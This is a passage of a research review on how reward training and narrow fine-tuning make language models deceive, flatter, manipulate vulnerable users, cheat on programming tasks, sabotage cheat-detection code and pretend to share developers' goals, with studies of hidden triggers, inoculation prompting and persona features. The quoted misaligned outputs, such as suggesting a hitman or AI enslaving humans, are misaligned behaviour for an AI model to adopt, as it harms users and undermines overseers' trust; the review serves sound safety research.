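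The girlfriend excuse, by contrast, looks like a copying error, the kind that occurs when a model learns what people say but not what makes it true. The excuse didn't help Cicero win territory, and the people who wrote such messages in the data may really have been on the phone.

Neither side reports how often Cicero deceived people compared with how often human players do. The designers measured whether Cicero's messages matched its plans at the time, while Park and colleagues chose striking examples. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a later study of Cicero playing against people, found that it won most games but had not mastered communication and persuasion. This suggests that its success came mostly from good moves, not clever lies. It doesn't settle how honest Cicero was, since Cicero could have deceived people without being skilled at it.

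Even if its critics are right, Cicero shows that a developer can reduce a failing that a model inherits without removing much of its skill. The players it copied lied routinely, and it beat most of them even though its designers limited its lying. But optimisation can produce betrayal even when every message comes from a model trained to sound honest.

### Rewards from people who can be fooled

More recent experiments start from large language models and reward them for pleasing users or winning over an audience. Williams and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of the simulated users were *gameable*: they rewarded replies they liked in the moment even when the advice would harm them later. The chatbots became flattering, manipulative and deceptive towards these users. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbots learned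 to single them out and behaved normally with everyone else. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) notes that the harmful behaviour persisted even when Williams and colleagues filtered the training data for safety.

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou had language models compete to sell products, win elections and attract attention on social media. Simulated audience members chose between the models' messages, and the researchers trained the models on the winning messages. They report that sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14 per cent. In the elections, votes rose by 4.9 per cent and disinformation by 22.3 per cent. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5 per cent and disinformation by 188.6 per cent. These are relative increases, so the last figure could reflect a small number of extra false posts. The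 models became less truthful even though they had been instructed to stick to the facts.

El and Zou's training is partly imitation, because the models learn to reproduce the winning messages, but the audience decides which messages win. If a small exaggeration wins slightly more often than the plain truth, the training set contains more exaggeration than the model produced, and the next version exaggerates more, even if no demonstrator is a liar.

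Eshuijs and colleagues studied which conditions make the problem worse by training 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on three tasks adapted from Williams and colleagues. Half the simulated users were gameable. In one example, a young woman who wants to be a model asks whether to take up smoking to stay thin, and the trained chatbot tells her to "Go for it!" But when a tired new parent asks about smoking to relax, it suggests healthier ways to manage stress.

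The researchers measured how much more each model exploited gameable users than other users. They then calculated the rank correlation between this gap and model size.

| Task | Correlation between size and exploitation |
|---|---|
| Acting as a therapist for users with ongoing problems | −0.84 |
| Giving general advice about a risky new habit | +0.81 |
| Answering political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer as therapists but more exploitative on the other two tasks. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice task step by step. They first told the model that it was a therapist, and after this change alone, larger models were no longer more exploitative. They then added notes saying which users were vulnerable, and finally removed differences in writing style between the two kinds of user. After the last step, the results were close to those of the therapist task.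 Larger models seem to respond better to a clear sign that someone needs care, but they are also better at noticing when someone's tone suggests a wish for approval.

The reward didn't require harm in any of these tasks. Replies could also score well by asking the user questions, for example, and on the therapist task many larger models learned safer ways to earn high scores. A narrow objective therefore doesn't determine which behaviours a model will learn, and details such as its assigned role can affect the result.

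### How much the human starting point explains

Every model in these experiments started with pre-training on human writing, and most had also learned to act as assistants, so the experiments don't compare pure reward with pure imitation. As with the haggling agents in *EvoEmo*, the reward may only have selected tactics that the models had already learned.

Eshuijs and colleagues' measurements help to separate these influences. Each model used the same network and role for both kinds of user, so a general tendency to flatter would largely cancel out in the difference between them. In one family of models, the three largest showed no difference between the two groups before training. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model was more exploitative on the therapist task than two smaller ones. The reward therefore seems to have caused the selective targeting, although the model may already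 have been able to use the tactics.

Earlier training still affected how easily models learned to exploit users. Two base models, which had no safety training, exploited gameable therapy users about as much as the smallest chat models did. Chat models the same size as those base models exploited them little or not at all, apparently because safety training had made harmful replies so rare that the reward seldom reinforced them.

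That protection depends on the training method. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message at a time, so a behaviour had to appear fairly often to be reinforced. Williams and colleagues collected 160 conversations in each round and trained on the 10 best and 10 worst, so a manipulative reply that occurred only once could be among the best. This may partly explain why their results differ, but the studies also used different models and mixtures of users.

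The users in Eshuijs and colleagues' experiments were also simulated. One language model played the satisfied or dissatisfied user, and another scored the harm. The scoring model agreed fairly well with human raters on which replies were worse, but tended to rate harmful advice as milder than they did. Real users might resist tactics that work on simulated users, as the people who walked away from Lewis and colleagues' agents did.

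A cleaner experiment would train a language model on reward alone, without any human text. But agents that develop a language only by working together for reward can become very successful while using messages that people can't understand. To manipulate people in English, a model has to learn English from them. For now, researchers can change the reward while keeping the pre-training fixed, but they can't remove the pre-training and still study the same behaviour.

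### When learning to cheat changes other behaviour

Training for reward can also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a language model on programming tasks with loopholes that let a program pass without solving the problem. They first gave the model information about this kind of cheating, through extra training documents or instructions, then trained it with reinforcement learning, which taught it to cheat regularly.

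The model went on to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims and pretended to share its developers' goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent with access to tools. Denison and colleagues (2024) had already found a milder version of this, in which models that learned easy forms of cheating sometimes went on to interfere with their own reward.

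The original cheating is clearly a failure found by optimisation, since the reward encouraged it. The wider misconduct is harder to classify, because sabotage didn't earn points on the programming tasks and the model had no human demonstrator to copy during reinforcement learning. The persona selection model would explain it if the characters who cheat in the pre-training text also tend to do other harmful things. Inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, greatly reduced the spread from cheating to other misconduct, as that theory predicts.

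If that is right, a narrow objective can bring out inherited failings that it never rewarded directly. The result matters because the tasks came from Anthropic's real training environments. However, the researchers had told the model about the loopholes, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would find them unaided. Eshuijs and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily reproduce the work, because the model is private and the paper gives few details of the training.

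### What a narrow objective prevents

A model rewarded for a narrow result doesn't need to copy everything people do. Leela's training gives no reward for moving too quickly when the clock runs low or for playing a fashionable opening that loses. Training tends to eliminate a human habit that lowers the score, if the program meets enough situations where it does. It can also remove useful restraint. Someone haggling over three hats may tell the truth because lying feels wrong, but a points total doesn't penalize lying itself.

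Whether this leads to manipulation depends partly on what the system can do and whose decisions affect its reward. A chess program can only make moves, and some refund models can only answer yes or no, however they were trained. If a refund model can also write to customers, a reward for low payouts favors messages that discourage valid claims, even though the objective is just as narrow.

Developers can change the objective to penalise false statements or to score whether the model treated the customer fairly. This would reduce the reward for manipulation wherever the scoring detects it. It would also broaden the objective, because the score would depend on a judgement about how people should treat one another as well as on a number at the end of the task.

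## Narrow training examples that change behaviour everywhere

MacDiarmid and colleagues' model changed in many ways at once when it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, so it is hard to tell which change led to the sabotage. Supervised fine-tuning allows a cleaner test because researchers choose the examples in advance. They can alter one feature of the examples, train a second model and compare the two.

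### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which the team first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. In one example, the user asked for a function that copies a file, and the assistant wrote one that also let anyone on the machine change the copy.

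As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in response to more than 80 per cent of new programming requests. The researchers also asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned. The model told a user fed up with their husband to consider a hitman, suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, and wrote that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

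The researchers had selected those eight questions. The 2025 paper reports a rate of about 6 per cent on a wider set of questions that they registered before testing. The effect also varies with the strength of the model, almost disappearing in weaker models and rising to about 50 per cent in GPT-4.1.

Betley and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that fine-tuning simply wore away the model's safety training. First, models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests didn't show the same broad misconduct, and the insecure-code models still refused most openly harmful requests. Second, the effect also appeared in a base model, which had no safety training to lose. That model answered every question with code, so the researchers placed the questions inside a small web application. It then gave misaligned answers more often than its post-trained counterpart, though the comparison is rough because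 some answers, such as a script that displayed the message "join my cult", count as both insecure code and misconduct.

Models trained on secure code stayed normal, so learning to write code is not enough to cause the harm. Stopping training early doesn't seem to be a remedy. When researchers tested an open model every 10 steps, its misconduct began to diverge from that of the secure-code model after about 40 steps, while it was still getting better at writing insecure code.

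### The same code, on request

In the most informative control, the assistant gave the same replies, but the user asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. A model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned on the standard questions. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent behind the assistant's replies matters as well as their content. The persona selection model also predicts this result.

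Inoculation prompting uses this control as a remedy. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried it on a harmless problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out after training, the resulting model answered in English, though still often in capitals.

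For insecure code, the instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model still learned to write insecure code without being told to, but almost all the broader misconduct disappeared. An instruction that described the specific habit of making subtle errors in code also worked, but a placebo with similar wording and no mention of errors did not.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad reply less surprising. If the instruction already makes that reply likely, the cloning loss starts low, and training should do much less to change the model's behaviour when the instruction is absent. To test this, they first taught a small model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The equivalent prompt for Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well.

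*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment in three models with 6.9 billion parameters from about 7 per cent to 0.2–0.3 per cent. But the method depends on finding an instruction that brings out the trait before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that candidate instructions often fail to do this, possibly because the model refuses. Asking the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor" worked better than the researchers' original wording.

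### Misconduct that waits for a cue

Good results on the standard questions can be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) returned to the control with the class and trained GPT-4.1 on it. The model behaved badly at a significant rate when the test questions included a statement that the task was for educational purposes. Similarly, the inoculation instruction could trigger misconduct in inoculated models, as could innocent instructions of similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning.

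Diluting the bad examples had the same drawback. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the eight questions both plainly and with an instruction to fill in the answer as Python text, a format that resembles the code examples.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, any mixture up to 90% insecure code | under 0.4% misaligned | under 2.1% |
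| Python format, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Python format, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Models still showed some misconduct in the Python format when insecure code made up only 5 per cent of their training data, and when they were trained on insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful conversations.

The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, 20 per cent of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, but never to a user bored on a road trip. Its score on a test of truthfulness did not fall, so an ordinary safety check would probably have missed the problem.

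*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on equal parts harmful advice and ordinary chat. Only one was clearly misaligned, at 18 per cent. Without tests that resemble the harmful half of the training data, nobody can tell whether the other five were safe or only appeared safe.

These results suggest that a model can learn a behaviour that extends beyond the training task without changing its whole character. Suppose the refund shop fine-tunes a model on its agents' replies, including their false excuses, along with plenty of honest text on other subjects. The model might answer general questions honestly but deceive people whenever a message looks like a support ticket, even if it concerns something the agents never handled.

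Dubiński and colleagues found lower rates of hidden misconduct when the model had written the training examples itself or when the examples included reasoning, though neither eliminated it. Both conditions usually hold in reinforcement learning, so inoculation may work better there than these experiments suggest.

### Bad advice, from machines and from people

Researchers soon found training data that produce a stronger effect than insecure code. Turner and colleagues (2025) wrote datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. A typical reply is that a kayaker heading for white water doesn't strictly need a helmet and life jacket. Betley and colleagues report that models trained on these datasets gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time.

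*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extends the result to models trained on wrong answers in eight subjects, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. Wrong answers in every subject caused more misalignment than insecure code did, and the amount was similar across subjects. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so a dataset can have this effect without looking shocking.

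Language models wrote almost all of these examples, often under instructions to be harmful. In those cases the imitation target is a model playing a bad adviser, and the fine-tuned model may be recovering that role, which makes it harder to tell where the failure comes from. Betley and colleagues showed that something like this can happen even when the training data contains very little evidence of the role. They told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue nearly 15,000 sequences of numbers. The results often included numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. They then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4o on the sequences without the instruction. It became misaligned, most clearly when the questions had the same format as the training data. Sequences from an ordinary GPT-4o had almost no effect.

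Data written by people are therefore an important check. For *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) collected chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site and trained one model on the most downvoted answers and another on the most upvoted. The downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too, so part of the change must come from something other than bad content. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken earlier safety training.

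### Why the narrow lesson is harder to learn

A model could fit training examples of bad medical advice by giving bad medical advice and behaving well otherwise. Soligo and colleagues (2026) asked in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* why training rarely produces such a model.

Researchers began with a model fine-tuned on 6,000 pieces of bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers to about 60 per cent of medical questions and 40 per cent of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects did not confine the misconduct to medical questions. General misconduct still appeared when only a sixth of the data was bad, and when the researchers added enough good advice to eliminate general misconduct, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

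The researchers succeeded by directly penalising changes in the model's behaviour outside medicine. For each medical example, they created a parallel question on another subject, such as finance. They then trained the model to minimise both the usual cloning loss on the medical data and its KL divergence from the original model on the parallel questions. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

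A weaker penalty could also appear to eliminate general misconduct, but the misconduct returned when the researchers scaled up the parameter changes from training. It did not return under this test when the penalty was strong enough.

They then compared the narrow and general solutions in three ways:

- *Efficiency.* The general solution fitted the medical examples better with a smaller change to the parameters.
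- *Stability.* When the researchers added noise to the learned change, the narrow solution's loss rose faster.
- *Persistence.* When they removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training, it drifted back to the general solution.

The general solution fits the medical examples better, even though both models have learned to give bad medical advice. One possible but untested reason is that a narrow model must also identify which questions are medical, and a few mistakes can raise its average loss a lot. As an invented example, suppose a general model gives every bad answer in the data a probability of 0.9. Its average loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. A narrow model does the same for 98 per cent of the questions but misclassifies the other 2 per cent as non-medical and gives their bad answers a probability of 0.0001. Its average loss is 0.98 × 0.11 + 0.02 × 9.2, or about 0.29.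 Such mistakes might occur on a question about jaw pain, which could belong to medicine or dentistry, though large models are usually very good at recognising medical questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing the learning rate schedule would make the narrow solution easier to reach. None of the schedules produced a model with clearly better general behaviour at the same or lower training loss. Misalignment usually increased as the model fitted its narrow data better.

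So this training causes broad harm by default, but the harm can be avoided. The weak and strong forms of the bundling claim differ in the same way, although here the "skill" is itself a failing. The remedy also requires the developer to know in advance which other behaviour to protect and to have examples of it.

### Old birds and innocent facts

Harmless examples can also change a model's behaviour broadly, and damage to safety training explains this less easily than it explains the spread of harmful behaviour. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for bird species. The model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were the 19th century. For example, it named the electric telegraph as a major recent invention.

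The training examples covered only bird names and included nothing about telegraphs. But someone who uses those names would probably be writing in the 19th century, so the model also learned something about the speaker that bears on many subjects besides birds.

Individually harmless facts can also add up to a harmful identity. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), the researcher Owain Evans describes fine-tuning a model on 90 answers to personal questions, such as who its favourite composer is. Many people share any one of these answers, so a filter that inspects one example at a time would have passed them all, but only Adolf Hitler fits the full set. The model began to call itself Hitler and express his political views, although the team had kept politics out of the data. The method also worked with US presidents who appear much less often in training text.

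Tan and colleagues found that training models on unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, made them misaligned, while training on popular tastes did not. This is strange because bad taste isn't malicious, and it is hard to say in advance what sort of person the data describe. Yet the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" reduced the misalignment here as well, which suggests that the model had somehow associated odd tastes with malice.

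A developer who trains a model to imitate a small part of a person's behaviour can therefore end up with more of that person's traits. Even if the refund agents' replies contain no lies, they might have a brusque manner or a regional turn of phrase, which a model could combine with what it has already learned about people who write that way. How far this happens with ordinary workplace data is unknown, since the bird names and Hitler's biography point to their source unusually clearly.

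### A line from one subject to another

Most of these experiments show only that a trait can spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a trait spreads as a model learns it more strongly. It covers unsafe advice and *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth. Models trained to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports were tested on subjects such as cooking, home repairs and cybersecurity. Models trained to be sycophantic about law or medicine were tested on finance, security and sport.

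They fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3, OLMo 3, and Falcon Mamba, whose architecture is quite different from the others'. Let p be the share of answers that show the trait. Across many training runs, the rates in the training subject and in another subject followed

Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the *probit* function, which converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It turns 50 per cent into 0, 84 per cent into about 1 and 16 per cent into about −1. The intercept α and the slope β depend on the pair of subjects.

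From medical advice to home repairs, the slope was between 0.56 and 0.70, depending on how the researchers judged the answers. The table uses a slope of 0.6 and an invented intercept of −0.6.

| Unsafe medical answers | Probit of that rate | After applying the formula | Predicted unsafe repair answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.84 | −1.10 | 13% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.60 | 27% |
| 80% | 0.84 | −0.10 | 46% |
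| 95% | 1.64 | 0.39 | 65% |

One way to picture this is that each question has some resistance to an unsafe answer, and these resistances follow a bell curve. Training pushes against them, and the model answers unsafely wherever the push exceeds the resistance. If the push on repair questions is always a fixed fraction of the push on medical questions, the two rates of unsafe answers will lie on a straight line after the probit transform. This is only an illustration, and nobody has found such a mechanism inside the models.

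Mukherjee and colleagues varied the learning rate, the length of training, the batch size and the number of examples. They also tried *weight decay*, which keeps parameters small, and *low-rank adaptation*, which trains a small addition to the network instead of all its parameters. These choices mostly moved a model along the line, while the line itself moved surprisingly little. A developer could go from the table's last row to its first, but could not get 95 per cent in medicine with 13 per cent in home repairs. In one model, changing the weight decay or the size of the low-rank addition altered the line's slope by at most 0.13.

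A line fitted to four of the models also gave useful predictions for the fifth, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. The predictions were less reliable for unsafe advice than for sycophancy, and some were badly wrong. For example, when models trained on extreme sports were tested on medicine, OLMo had a slope of 0.16, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. A developer also needs test results from both subjects to fit the line, so the line can't reveal a cue like the fishing trip if nobody thought to test it.

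### Changing only the later layers

The choice of which layers to train did change the slope for unsafe advice. A network processes text through a series of layers, and Mukherjee and colleagues tried training only three consecutive ones. Training the last three gave a shallower slope than training the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons.

A shallower slope doesn't guarantee less harm, because the intercept may differ too. The researchers therefore compared pairs of runs that had learned the trait equally well in the training subject. Across all comparisons, the late-layer models gave fewer unsafe answers outside that subject 63 per cent of the time, and the median difference was only 2 percentage points. But where both models gave unsafe answers at least half the time in the training subject, the late-layer models gave fewer unsafe answers outside it in 94 per cent of comparisons, by a median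 of 28 percentage points.

The reason is unclear, and the method may also limit useful learning. In a separate test on reading comprehension, when later layers were trained, a given gain in accuracy on familiar material likewise came with a smaller gain on new kinds of text. If a developer wanted a refund model's patience to carry over to other conversations, the method might reduce that carry-over along with the spread of bad habits.

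Sycophancy, by contrast, occurred at almost the same rate in other subjects as in the training subject, whichever layers the researchers trained. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily. The format may also contribute, because in their printed examples from both law and medicine, a user gives a name and states a mistaken belief. A model may treat these as the same situation, whereas unsafe advice about skateboarding has less in common with unsafe advice about food.

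### What counts as a misaligned answer

People can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so nearly all these rates come from another language model acting as a judge. The rates depend heavily on the choice of judge and instructions. Mukherjee and colleagues scored 547,156 answers about medicine and home repairs using two sets of instructions. They found 25.4 per cent unsafe with their own instructions and 4.3 per cent misaligned with those of Betley and colleagues, which target more flagrant misconduct. The slopes were similar in both cases, so the relation between subjects is more reliable than any single percentage.

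Model judges also agree only moderately with people. When Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand, their scores correlated at about 0.6 with those of their model judge, which correlated roughly as well with two other models.

The results also depend on the questions asked. Zhang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's average harmlessness score could range from 73 to 99 out of 100 across questions, and that the questions from the original insecure-code study almost always produced the worst behaviour. Format also has a large effect. Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers from every insecure-code model they tested when they asked for the answer in Python. "Broad" misalignment is therefore very uneven, and a figure such as 20 per cent applies only to a particular model on a particular set of questions.

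Even the length of the training replies can distort a result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, mostly because the good and bad replies differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the model misaligned and then aligned again.

Distinguishing misalignment from incompetence is harder. A model that has learned wrong facts may give dangerous advice by mistake, and a judge that scores only harm will count this as misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a benchmark that compares each model before and after fine-tuning on measures of eight kinds of misconduct, and pairs every harmful dataset with a similar harmless one. It also measures capability and coherence, to avoid mistaking a model that has only become worse at answering for one that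 has taken on a bad character.

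## Evidence from inside the models

A judge that reads only a model's answers can't tell whether the bad ones come from a harmful character, wrong facts or a habit tied to one format. Researchers can also examine and change the numbers a network computes while producing an answer. If the inference account is right that narrow training selects a character, something corresponding to that character should exist inside the model before the training starts. Training should strengthen it, and changing it directly should change how the model behaves.

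### Activations, directions and steering

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, called *activations*. In the model Nadaf studied, the list has 5,120 entries. A single entry rarely means much, so researchers look for fixed patterns across the whole list, called *directions*, and measure how strongly each one is present.

Suppose the list had only two entries, (3, 4), and the direction (1, 0) stood for rudeness. The amount of rudeness is then 3. *Steering* changes this amount while the model is writing. Adding two units gives (5, 4), and removing the direction gives (0, 4). For activations h and a direction v of length one, the two operations are

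adding: h → h + c·v

removing: h → h − (h·v)v

If adding the direction makes the answers ruder, and adding a random direction of the same size doesn't, then the direction can cause rudeness. This test doesn't show whether the model uses the direction when it is rude without steering. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) likens steering to a "blunt instrument", because steered answers sometimes stop making sense or end abruptly.

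In 2025, Chen and colleagues found directions in a model's activations, which they called *persona vectors*, by comparing two states of the same model. The model answers a set of questions under an instruction that brings out a trait, such as sycophancy, and again under one that suppresses it. A judge throws out answers that don't match the instruction, and the vector is the difference between the average activations in the two sets.

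The other common tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them. Researchers don't choose these directions, called *features*, but name them after training by reading the texts that activate each one most.

### Traits that form early

According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that the further fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector, the more the model showed the corresponding trait. They proposed measuring training data against the vectors to flag suspicious datasets in advance. The refund shop could check its agents' replies for sycophancy this way before training on them.

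A vector taken from a finished assistant might be a product of its post-training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) therefore examined 17 checkpoints saved during the pre-training of an open model with 7 billion parameters. They could extract a working vector for "evil", meaning a wish to harm or manipulate people, after about 0.22 per cent of pre-training. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant, although the earliest pointed in a different direction from the final ones (similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means identical). A second open model gave similar results. The model can therefore represent these traits long before anyone trains it to be an assistant, as must be true if the persona selection model is right. These results don't establish that narrow fine-tuning works through those representations.

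Chen and colleagues also tried *preventative steering*, in which developers add the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The model then has less reason to learn the trait, much as with inoculation prompting. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this on three models and found that the method still changed which requests the models refused, though how much depended on the trait. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt that did the opposite. Steering a small model away from a misaligned persona during training raised misconduct from 24 to 51 per cent, possibly because training compensated for the steering, but they ran each version only once.

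### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers at OpenAI looked for what changes inside GPT-4o when training on wrong answers makes it misaligned. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the base model's activations, so its 2.1 million features describe what the model had learned before it became an assistant. They then compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most.

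The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers named the toxic persona, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a wartime airman joking about firing on a crowd. Adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers. Subtracting it removed almost all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, but worked less well on one trained on bad legal information. The change in this feature alone also distinguished every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

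Several of the next strongest features were related to sarcasm, which makes sense, since a person who advises you never to see a doctor may well be joking. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers and showed more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction than models trained on subtly wrong advice. Steering with the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend crimes but didn't make it get more facts wrong. Even in this study, the best evidence for a single controlling character, training on different kinds of bad data seems to activate different mixtures of characters.

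The researchers also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad advice or insecure code. It became broadly misaligned too, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy persona". A reward is one number per answer, which is far less information than a written demonstration contains. The researchers suggest that the reward drew on something the model already represented. If so, optimisation produced the narrow failure, and the model inherited the wider misconduct from characters in its pre-training text.

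The toxic persona feature could serve as an early warning. Its activity rose when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although the model still showed no misconduct on the usual questions. It also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks but passed the same questions. The paper's proposed fix looks less reliable. Training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its measured misconduct to 0.1 per cent, but Dubiński and colleagues later found that models repaired this way can still misbehave when given a cue, and the questions used here contained no such cue.

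### The Assistant as a place on a map

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play a wide range of characters, 275 roles from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, the roles differed most along a direction with fantastical characters at one end and evaluators, tutors and analysts at the other. The default Assistant was near the second end. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role to the default Assistant.

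Steering a model away from the Assistant made it more willing to take on another identity. When asked to act as an economist, Qwen normally still identified itself as a language model, but the steered version wrote that it was born in São Paulo. Lu and colleagues also steered two base models, which had not been post-trained to be an assistant, along the same axis and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The models increasingly described the work of therapists and consultants. The Assistant seems to have developed from helpful human types that the models had learned before post-training.

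Distance from the Assistant is also loosely correlated with harm. When Qwen had played a role and then received a harmful request, the correlation between its position on the axis and its rate of harmful replies was between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon was more harmful. Leaving the default character seems to allow bad behavior without guaranteeing it.

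Lu and colleagues then tried *activation capping*, which leaves the model alone until its position on the axis falls below a threshold τ, and then moves it back to the threshold:

h → h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

If the threshold is 5, the formula adds 2 to a position of 3 and nothing to a position of 6. On prompts that told the model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent, with no loss in total score across tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The reported setting was the best of many on these same tests, so the result probably overstates how well the method works. It still counts against the strong form of the bundling claim, because a narrow intervention on character removed much of the misconduct without reducing the measured skills overall. However, none of the tests involved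 persuasion, where skill and failing would be hardest to separate.

### Villains on the web

If misaligned models draw on characters from pre-training, researchers should be able to find where those characters come from. Vetter and colleagues repeated OpenAI's comparison on four open models and picked out about 30 suspicious features in each. Around a fifth of these produced misaligned answers when added to a well-behaved model, while randomly chosen features almost never did. The strongest, in Gemma 3, was active on attempts to coax an assistant into an "evil" mode. Steering with it made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning.

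Vetter and colleagues then ran a million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each harmful feature. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination and control, first-person accounts of abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces on many subjects. The web documents stand in for the models' training data, which their makers haven't published. The ranking can therefore show what a feature responds to without proving that similar documents in the training data created it.

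A more direct test gave a surprising result. The researchers fine-tuned models on the villainous documents themselves, tidied up and presented as an assistant's replies. They also had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, and did the same with documents picked at random. For Gemma 3, the highest rates of misconduct were:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
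|---|---|---|
| Villainous web documents, tidied up | 4.6% | 32% |
| New question-and-answer pairs based on them | 10.4% | 10% |
| New pairs based on random documents | 4.0% | not above 10% |

Pairs based on villainous content did more harm than pairs based on random pages, so the content mattered. But training on text about villains was not enough on its own. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role, and that text in the form of an assistant's answer does this more efficiently. Format seems a more likely explanation than the wording of machine-written text, because the downvoted chemistry answers that Zhang and colleagues used were also answers to questions, and they caused some broad misalignment even though people wrote them.

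For the refund shop, this would make a novel about a swindler in the training data less worrying than a few hundred support replies written as a swindler would write them.

### Blocking a character during training

The studies so far mostly looked inside models that were already misaligned, or steered models that were not being trained. Nadaf tested whether narrow training uses a structure found before the training began.

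The model wrote a reply under a neutral instruction, then read it twice, once after the speaker was described as dangerously reckless and once after the speaker was described as carefully cautious. Since the reply was identical, any difference in activations came from the description. Nadaf did this in four subjects, including code and sport, and kept the four main directions of difference in each. Such a set of directions is called a *subspace*.

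The four subspaces overlapped substantially, averaging 0.51 on a scale where 1 means complete overlap and chance would give about 0.0008. The part they shared overlapped only 0.18 with a subspace for writing style found in a similar way, so the four subspaces captured more than style.

Next, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on reckless advice while removing the shared subspace from its activations at every step. Broad misconduct fell from 27.7 per cent of answers to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 per cent. The shared subspace partly overlaps with the Assistant direction that Lu and colleagues found, so Nadaf repeated the test without the overlapping part, and misconduct was still zero.

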